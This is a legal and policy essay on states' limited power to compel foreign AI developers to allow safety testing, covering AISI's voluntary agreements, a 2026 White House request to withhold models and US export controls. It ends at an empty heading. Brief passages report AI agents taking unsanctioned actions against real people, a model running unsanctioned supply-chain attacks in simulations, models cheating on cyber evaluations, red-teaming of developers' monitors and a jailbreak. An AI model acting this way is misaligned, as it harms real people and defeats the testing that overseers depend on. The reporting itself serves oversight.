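# Legal limits on a state's power to test AI firms headquartered abroad

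## What a state can demand of a company based abroad

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack itself, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models (frontier models). Any other government that wants to test one, especially before its release (pre-deployment testing), needs access from a company whose staff, money and computers are mostly in another country. Some companies agree voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, depends on such agreement because it is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone. If a company refuses, a government's options depend on what the law allows it to order a foreign company to do, and what it can do to a company that ignores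 the order.

International lawyers distinguish between jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce. The first is a state's authority to make law that applies to people, property or conduct, and the second is its authority to compel compliance with that law. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes both definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), a 2018 summary of US foreign relations law that lawyers elsewhere also consult. The Restatement has a third category, jurisdiction to adjudicate, for the work of courts and tribunals. States have broad authority to make law for people abroad but almost none to enforce it there, and this gap causes most of the difficulty in testing foreign AI firms.

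### The Lotus judgment

The classic case began on the night of 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer Lotus ran into a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank and eight Turks died. The Lotus went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for what he did aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

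France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting the prosecution. In 1927 the court disagreed, on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may apply its own law in its own courts to events abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it, and it found no such rule here, since the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship. But the court was much stricter about a state exercising its power on another state's territory, which it held was forbidden unless custom or a treaty allows it. Turkey had kept to that rule, because it arrested Demons only after he came ashore. If the Lotus had sailed home to Marseille instead, Turkish law would still have applied to him, but the Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

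Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and lawyers now describe the freedom to legislate somewhat more narrowly. The Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and the thing it regulates, usually based on territory, nationality, national security or a crime that concerns all states. Ryngaert regrets that its drafters did not define the phrase further. It is unclear, for instance, whether it is enough that a foreign payment in dollars clears through an American bank account. Still, according to *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024), few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to extend their laws abroad. States are also doing so more often, and the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) gives the growing number of multinational corporations as one reason.

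### Effects felt at home

The effects doctrine is the most useful connection for a government worried about a foreign AI model. Under the Restatement, as reproduced in *Territorial Principle* from the open casebook H2O, a state may make law about conduct that "has a substantial effect within its territory", wherever the conduct took place.

The best-known examples come from competition law. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurance companies in Britain whose dealings had hurt insurers in the United States, even though British law already regulated those companies. Justice Scalia objected that the majority had given too little weight to Britain's interests. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the EU's Court of Justice had likewise declined to weigh other states' interests before applying European competition law to foreign producers.

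The idea behind Scalia's objection appeared in the 1987 edition of the Restatement, which said that international law forbids a state from regulating foreign conduct where doing so would be unreasonable, given everyone's interests. The 2018 edition treats this only as a principle that American judges use to interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that states do not act as if they had such a general duty, but thinks something like it follows from older principles, such as proportionality and non-intervention. A developer arguing that a foreign testing law is unlawful in itself would have to rely on this limited support.

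A chatbot with millions of users in a country plainly has effects there, but the effects doctrine is harder to apply to a model that is still in the laboratory and has had none. Pre-deployment testers need access to models at that stage. The 1987 Restatement also covered conduct *intended* to have effects in the territory, which would help a state justify testing them. More simply, the legislature could attach the duty to the sale, barring companies from offering a model in the country until the state has tested it. The state would then be regulating its own market, which is about as safe a legal basis as it could have.

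### The connections a state can use

Enforcement depends on what the company has within reach.

A subsidiary is a company under local law. The state can fine it, search its premises, freeze its bank account and prosecute its directors. But the subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent, so an order against the subsidiary does not automatically bind the parent. A branch office is part of the foreign company itself, so serving papers there counts as serving the whole company, but the office may have few assets worth seizing.

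A state has a different kind of power over a foreign company that sells there. It can base fines on the company's revenue, forbid further sales, and give orders to local customers and intermediaries. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists measures a domestic regulator could impose on AI services inside its territory: licences for each deployment, identity checks on users, filters on outputs, limits on the rate of use, and an off-switch. These measures don't affect a foreign provider that doesn't sell there.

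Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act does for many providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). The authorities can write to the representative, who must answer them but is unlikely to have the model itself.

Even a few local staff give a state leverage over a foreign company, because it can summon, question and, if the law makes refusal a crime, arrest people on its soil. It can also search and seize data and computers there, and give orders to whoever runs the data centre. But another government may also have a claim over the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. It could identify no operator for another 36% of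 the value, so the American share may be higher. The United States has a claim over these American-run data centres because of who operates them, alongside the host state's claim based on location. Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim does not by itself give a state control, which depends on enforcement power, agreements between states and the company's cooperation.

### Three developers, seen from London

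Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is American. Parliament could regulate it as it would a British bank, without claiming any extraterritorial power. Officials with the right statutory powers could search the offices and question the researchers, but they might not find the model there. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are all that anyone needs to run or alter it. If the weights are stored in an American data centre under another Alphabet company's control, a British judge would have to decide whether the London company controls something its parent can lock it out of.

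OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and offices in London. Britain can serve legal papers on them, seize any assets they hold in the country and put pressure on their British staff, though those staff may not have access to an unreleased model. A company could also close its London office. It would find it harder to give up its British customers, so Britain probably has more leverage through its control of access to the British market.

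If a developer has no office, staff or servers in the country but sells there, the state can threaten to restrict its sales. If it doesn't sell there either, the state can test only what the public can get. When the model's weights are free to download, the state can test it extensively without an order, but only after release. When the developer keeps the model on its own computers, the state can buy a subscription and test the public version, with all its filters on.

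### What a tester may want

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. A government might ask for any of the following within these categories.

- Documents, such as the developer's own test results, a description of the training data or a list of safeguards. They are the easiest thing to hand over, and by themselves they leave the tester taking the company's word.
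- API access, meaning use of the model remotely on the developer's computers. The tester sends prompts and reads the answers, which can expose dangerous abilities but covers only a sliver of the possible inputs.
- A version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It shows what the model can really do, and a dishonest tester could use it to plan an attack.
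- Source code, the software that trains and runs the model and the tools around it. The surrounding software can change performance a good deal even when the model stays the same.
- Weights. Holding them allows the deepest tests, and a leak is irreversible.
- A look at unreleased models, the only way to find a danger before the public meets it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers might use some dangerous systems only internally, in which case no public version would ever exist to test.

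A developer can give testers more than API access without handing over the model's weights. It can let them inspect the model's internal activity, or retrain the model on their own data, through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or it can invite them to its premises. This is safer than giving them a copy, but it still carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal details of its size and design.

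### Why testing is a heavier duty than answering questions

A company can answer a state's questions once, by email, from existing records. Testing requires its engineers to set up accounts, switch off filters, prepare a special version of the system, keep it stable and stay available while foreign officials work on it. Most of this work happens in the company's home country. An ordinary statutory power to demand information does not clearly cover it, so a legislature that wants to require it would be wise to say so expressly.

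Testing also takes time just before release, when a delay is hardest on the developer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, testers have had far less. In 2025, AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving testers a month before release may delay the release by a month. If the developer instead keeps changing the model during that month, the test results will be for a version it never releases.

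Grudging compliance is also harder to detect than a false answer, which leaves a document that someone can later check against others. A developer that gives testers a slow connection, a weaker version of its model or an unhelpful contact has technically provided access, and the testers may not know what they missed.

Charnock and colleagues, however, think that companies can manage most of the security and staffing costs with methods common in other industries, and note that developers often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. That seems right, but the feasibility of testing a willing foreign company doesn't show that a state can compel an unwilling one to submit.

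### When the company refuses

Suppose Britain passed a law requiring 20 business days of testing, on a version without safeguards, before any company could offer a frontier model to British users, and a Californian developer with many British subscribers refused to comply. No state has yet pursued such a case to its conclusion, but Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has taken similar steps with foreign websites under the Online Safety Act.

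Once the government serves the order, the developer can challenge it. A company with a business to protect in Britain will probably do so there. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that three of the largest platforms failed to show in court that the regulator's requests were disproportionately burdensome. A company with nothing in Britain may sue at home instead. The American forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms did this in August 2025, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed their suit in September 2026 because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign state, is immune. According to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, the judge said the forums wanted to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". After such a dismissal, the order still stands in Britain.

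The next step is a fine. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for withholding information, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000, and later fined it £520,000 for other breaches. Ofcom (2026) reports a £30,000 fine for a pornography provider that did not answer an information request, on top of £700,000 for missing age checks. Fines of this size would not matter to a frontier developer, but the Act's maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue would.

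If the developer has British assets, collecting a fine is fairly simple, because the regulator can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs. If it has none, the record of collection is poor. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, lists 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that sum. Most of the unpaid fines are probably weak evidence of how large AI companies would respond, since Ofcom began with small and often evasive services and expects bigger firms to pay.

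To collect a fine in California, the British government would need an American court to enforce it. The judge in the 4chan case did not decide whether Ofcom's fines are enforceable there, but he hinted that they may not be. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer Byrne (2026), quotes his remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penalties at all. The在remark about penalties matters more for an AI developer, because a fine for refusing a safety test looks like a penalty, while it is far from clear that the test itself would violate the right to free speech. Treaties are little help, since the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, as the law firm Katten's note *A Byrne storm is brewing* observes.

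If Parliament had made refusal a crime, the government could prosecute individuals. But it could not punish an executive who never visits Britain unless the United States cooperated. The Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises the US Congress, describes the same obstacle for American investigators working abroad, who need at least the host country's acquiescence and preferably its help.

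Testers also can't simply hack into a foreign company's systems. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK Supreme Court refused Bahrain immunity from a claim that its agents had remotely put spyware on two activists' laptops in Britain. The lower courts had treated the hacking as an act in Britain, though the hackers were elsewhere. Two of the five Supreme Court judges dissented, holding that the result is inconsistent with international law, so the point isn't settled everywhere. But if a British agency broke into a Californian server and an American court took the majority's view, Britain would have little ground to object.

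The government's remaining option is to restrict access to the British market. It can ban the model and, with suitable powers, order internet providers, app stores and payment companies in Britain to cut the developer off. This requires no foreign court and is the threat most likely to work, because a developer may well prefer a month of testing to losing its British customers. If the developer chooses to leave, the government gets no test and may have no legal case against it. Ofcom, for example, cannot at present seek a blocking order against a site that has stopped breaking the law by shutting out British users, even if the site still owes a fine. The model would still go on sale elsewhere, and a criminal abroad could use it to attack a British hospital.

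As a last resort, a state can ask the US government to press the company to cooperate, but the US government may want the opposite. In June 2026 it applied export controls to the use of a running AI model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who called this the first such case. A developer could in future receive a British order to open its model to foreign testers and an American order forbidding it.

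## The UK institute's voluntary access and its interruption in September 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Britain had relied on the companies' goodwill for almost three years and had no legal means of requiring access, so it lobbied against the request. The White House reversed its position in October.

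### A directorate without powers

AISI is a team of civil servants inside a government department. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in November 2023, and it became a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Some press reports from September still place it in the old department.

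The move changed which minister AISI answers to, but gave it no new powers. A directorate is not a separate legal person, so its staff can do only what their minister could lawfully do. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), an English court held that the king's messengers had no right to search a writer's house on a minister's warrant, because no law authorised it. A minister still needs legal authority to impose a duty or a penalty, which nearly always means an Act of Parliament. Parliament has passed no Act giving AISI such authority, so it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a company that refuses it access.

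A minister generally does not need an Act of Parliament to do things a private person could do, such as asking a company for access, signing an agreement with it or publishing what the testers found. AISI works on this basis. Its website describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", which is legally accurate.

### The summit pledges

The first promises of access came from the summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement of what the participants had "recognised". The participants included ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Neither China's government nor any Chinese developer was listed. The UK government's press release said the participants had agreed that governments "have a role in seeing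 that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs". That wording does not specify which government tests which model, or when. A chair's statement is also a weak instrument, because it is the host's account of a meeting and the other participants do not sign it.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Less than six months later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet done so for AISI. When Computer Weekly asked the science department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

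Those agreements were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, accepted in May 2024 at a summit run by Britain and South Korea. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls these "voluntary commitments". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that other companies had joined by February 2025.

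The Seoul commitments are more specific than the Bletchley statement about what a company should publish, but they give a foreign tester less support. They ask companies to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, a company's home government, and other bodies that this government deems appropriate. Read literally, this makes AISI's role in testing an American model depend partly on the US government. A US official defending the September 2026 request could have cited the Seoul text, though there is no sign that anyone did.

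Neither summit created a body to hear complaints or a penalty for companies that broke their commitments. Those companies risked embarrassment, which they evidently found tolerable after April 2024.

### The three memoranda

Britain has since signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation, with each of the three leading Western developers. Only the last memorandum, with Google DeepMind, promises AISI access to models.

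Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first memorandum in February 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties say they "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. They don't mention access to models before release. Anthropic could therefore withhold a model from AISI without departing from the memorandum, as long as some joint research continued.

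OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025, with more tentative wording. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties will collaborate to understand and reduce risks, and this "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. OpenAI described the terms on its website as "non-binding commitments to explore" various possibilities.

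Google DeepMind went furthest, in December 2025, when it undertook to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months (*Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, 2025). The parties did not define "priority" or specify that access would come before release. Although Google DeepMind is based in London, the company named in the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so Britain's counterpart is still American. Google DeepMind and AISI have a separate research memorandum, which Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe as covering shared access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas".

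All three government memoranda contain nearly the same sentence, which describes the document as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to" any binding agreements. English courts give effect to such wording. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), a dispute between paper manufacturers and their American distributor, the House of Lords held that a long-term agreement was unenforceable because the parties had written that it was not a legal agreement. But it also held that individual orders the manufacturers had accepted under the agreement were ordinary contracts. Similarly, if AISI and a developer sign confidentiality terms for a particular test, those terms may well bind them both, even though the developer had no duty to offer the test.

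None of the memoranda has a clause on breach, arbitration or damages. The government could in theory penalise an uncooperative company informally by no longer buying its software, but this would be awkward because it says in the Google document that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for government contracts. The science department, which made all three arrangements, also no longer exists in the form that signed them. If they had been enforceable contracts, lawyers would have had to work out who inherited the rights. As it was, the Cabinet Office only needed the companies to keep cooperating.

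### From 1 September to 12 October 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, available only to vetted users. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had tested the model for its ability to speed up AI research. AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported this about a week later, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) says this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

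Anthropic gave no direct explanation. But in its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it wrote that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. So the US government already had a say in who received the model three weeks before the public heard of any request about AISI.

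The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Accounts that list "the GPT-6 models" among those withheld are therefore too broad.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two smaller models related to Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle.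 A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the day after Politico published it, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

It is less certain that AISI missed the three September models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to those launches and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had declined to submit within a month, but neither company confirmed this to ITPro. AISI probably did miss them, since the request covered new models and the launches came just before the story broke. The only well-established case is Mythos 5.1, which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it did not have access to.

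The American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make US systems secure before developers shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first because the companies are American. The official added that the government had followed this policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American networks too, and officials might want time to repair those before more people could use it. But this is a better argument against selling the model widely than against lending it to a few dozen vetted testers in an allied government. AISI had also recently made the embarrassing disclosure that AI agents in one of its cyber tests, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". That might have worried Washington,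 but the official did not mention it.

The claim of a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. American testers may have already finished with Astra by then, in which case the policy was to let the United States test first. Or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. It is unclear from the reports which explanation is correct.

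Britain responded with diplomacy. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, describes several weeks of talks with the developers and American officials, from a meeting the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump at the UN on 22 September, the day of the three launches. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, and it credited Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

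Narayan made the statement the next day, and it confirmed less than the headlines reported. He told Parliament that the aim had been to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release, wording that does not acknowledge the interruption, and he did not mention the American request. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico did not list Google among the companies the White House had approached, although the Telegraph included Google DeepMind among those whose models AISI could now see again. Narayan did not say whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. A newspaper report, a minister's general assurance and the absence of any denial are decent evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI resumed sharing, but there is no dated list of the models they shared.

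### What force the American request had

None of the reports names a statute, regulation or licence condition behind the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters report, says that the administration "requested" developers not to share, while Butcher writes that it "ordered" them to stop. "Requested" is more likely to be right, because the office involved, the Office of the National Cyber Director, does not license exports and has no general power to give companies instructions. Congress created it in 2021 to advise the president and coordinate cyber policy across government. The Commerce Department controls exports, and the US government used that department's powers when it wanted to bind Anthropic in June 2026.

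As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused without breaking the law, but they had good reason to comply. Three months earlier the government had cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models, and the company could guess what might follow a refusal. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. These accounts can both be true, because an administration can give no formal approvals and still let companies know whom it would prefer they didn't supply.

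An informal request is in some ways harder to resist than an order. An order has a text, a legal basis and an expiry date or a route of appeal, and a company can show it to a disappointed partner. The September request had none of these publicly, so British officials first had to read about the Mythos 5.1 decision as if it were Anthropic's own. But the White House could drop the request without amending a rule or losing a court case, and did so within three weeks of Politico's report.

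### Whether Britain had a remedy

AISI had no effective legal remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed no enforceable agreement, so it could not sue them for breach of contract. It also had no statutory power to use against them, and the wider powers that ministers and campaigners were discussing in 2026 did not yet exist.

A claim against the US government would have gone no better, because an English court would have held the government immune, much as the federal judge in Washington held Ofcom immune when 4chan sued. It is also hard to identify an international obligation that the United States had broken. A state's claim to jurisdiction is strongest when it tells companies on its own territory what to do with their own products, and no treaty obliges the United States to let an ally inspect those products first.

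The two governments came closest to a promise in April 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed to test advanced models jointly and, in AISI's summary, to "share model access". The two sides later wrote of "advancing the partnership" between the institutes and "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government. British diplomats could reasonably complain that the September request went against the spirit of both documents, but they could not take either to a tribunal.

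Britain still had the same access as any customer. Fable 5.1 was on general sale and had the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. AISI could test it from the day of release, with the public safeguards on. The institute could not access the model before its public release or run the version with looser safeguards.

### The case for asking nicely

Ministers and the companies are the main defenders of voluntary access, and AISI's record is their best evidence. Six months after the government set it up, AISI published results on leading models' abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. The Online Safety Act, by comparison, became law more than four years after Britain's first detailed proposals on online safety. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

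The work has since become more demanding. In 2025 AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. In spring 2026 it evaluated the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff have also attacked the internal monitoring systems that developers use to catch misbehaving models. It would be hard to get that kind of access through an ordinary information notice, and a company would probably be slow to volunteer it to an inspector who could fine it for what they found.

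Isaac and Larter give the company's side of this argument. They say that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models, and they call outside partnerships an important element of its safety work. They have an obvious interest in presenting cooperation as sufficient. Still, they describe the two teams sharing data and publishing research together, and it is hard to imagine a regulator doing that with a company it might soon have to prosecute.

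There is some evidence that depending on AI firms' goodwill has not made AISI lenient toward them. On 28 September, during the interruption, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on.) Outsiders cannot know, though, whether AISI has softened or dropped other findings.

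### The case against relying on it

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report prepared for the Seoul summit, welcomed the companies' pledges there but told Tech Monitor that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". There was already evidence for his view, because three developers had not yet provided access in April 2024, which showed that companies may not do what they say. The interruption in September 2026 showed a second weakness, which is that a company willing to cooperate could still stop because a more powerful government asked it to. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company has no legal duty to cite in response. If British law had required the test, Anthropic could at least have told the White House that it faced a penalty in London. This might not have changed the outcome, but it would have forced the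 two governments to deal with each other openly and earlier.

Narayan nearly conceded the general point in his October statement, when he told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. His solution was independent testing by AISI, which relies on those same companies to hand over the models. By late October the Westminster press was also raising doubts. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

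Relying on voluntary access also limits what Britain can learn about developers that have not agreed to it. AISI has tested Chinese models whose weights are free to download, and in 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It needed no permission to run these tests, but a dangerous result would have come too late to stop the models' release.

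A statutory power would not have solved everything in September. A law that tied testing to sales in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there, so the company's actual conduct would have complied with it. The law would more easily have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models, if the companies meant to sell them to British customers. For Fable 5.1, the outcome would have depended on the drafting. If the law covered each product separately, AISI would have received only the guarded version. If it covered the underlying model in whatever form the developer holds it, selling Fable 5.1 to the British public would have obliged Anthropic to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 too.

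## The US export-control directive of June 2026 and the sharing of model weights

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its two newest models without a licence. It used export law, which Congress wrote mainly for machines, chips and technical know-how. The same law applies to an American developer that wants to send a model's weights to AISI, or to let an AISI tester examine a model's internals in California.

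### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Whether an item they cover needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most ordinary software can go to Britain without a licence.

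Sending or taking an item out of the United States by any means is an export, including emailing a file or carrying a laptop onto a plane. A company also makes an export, called a "deemed export", when it releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The export is deemed to be to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For example, a Californian engineer who explains a controlled chip design to a visiting Briton has, in law, exported it to Britain.

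"Release" has a fairly narrow meaning. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor potential access is necessarily a release, because neither reveals the underlying technology. The deemed-export rule also covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run.

The regulations do not cover published technology and software, meaning those the public can get without restrictions on passing them on. A developer that posts its weights for free download therefore needs no licence, even if someone in Beijing downloads them, and AISI needs no American permission to test them. The exception is harder to apply to a public chatbot. It looks weak for Anthropic, which had made its models' answers widely available but kept the software to itself, although Harvard Law Review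 calls it a "plausible out" for the company.

### A licence requirement by letter

BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that adds it to the Commerce Control List. It can also tell a single company that it now needs a licence, by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

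The letter takes effect immediately, and a company that disobeys it risks criminal and civil penalties. BIS does not have to publish it, invite comments or consult other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not required it, according to S&P Global (2026).

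### The control on weights, January to May 2025

The Biden administration had tried to control model weights through ordinary rulemaking. In its last week, in January 2025, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added model weights to the control list for the first time. It covered models whose weights had not been published and whose training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. Models with published weights were exempt, however large.

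The rule required a licence worldwide, except for recipients in 18 close allies, including Britain. The recipient's ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in the United States or one of those countries, and the exception came with security conditions. For most other destinations, BIS would refuse a licence by default. AISI could probably have received a closed model's weights without a licence if a developer had wanted to send them.

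Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement, which is less final than a repeal. Either way, BIS never enforced the control on weights, and when it moved against Anthropic a year later, it had no list entry for AI models to rely on.

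### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos had looser safeguards and restricted access. The 5.1 versions released in September followed the same arrangement.

The two sides disagree about what happened over the next three days, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

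Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a limited jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work.

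Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave no reason in it for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions were as broad as the regulations allow. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts that now needed a licence: sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to foreign persons in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until Lutnick wrote again.

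Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic said one narrow flaw had led the government to in effect recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether using a model is an export

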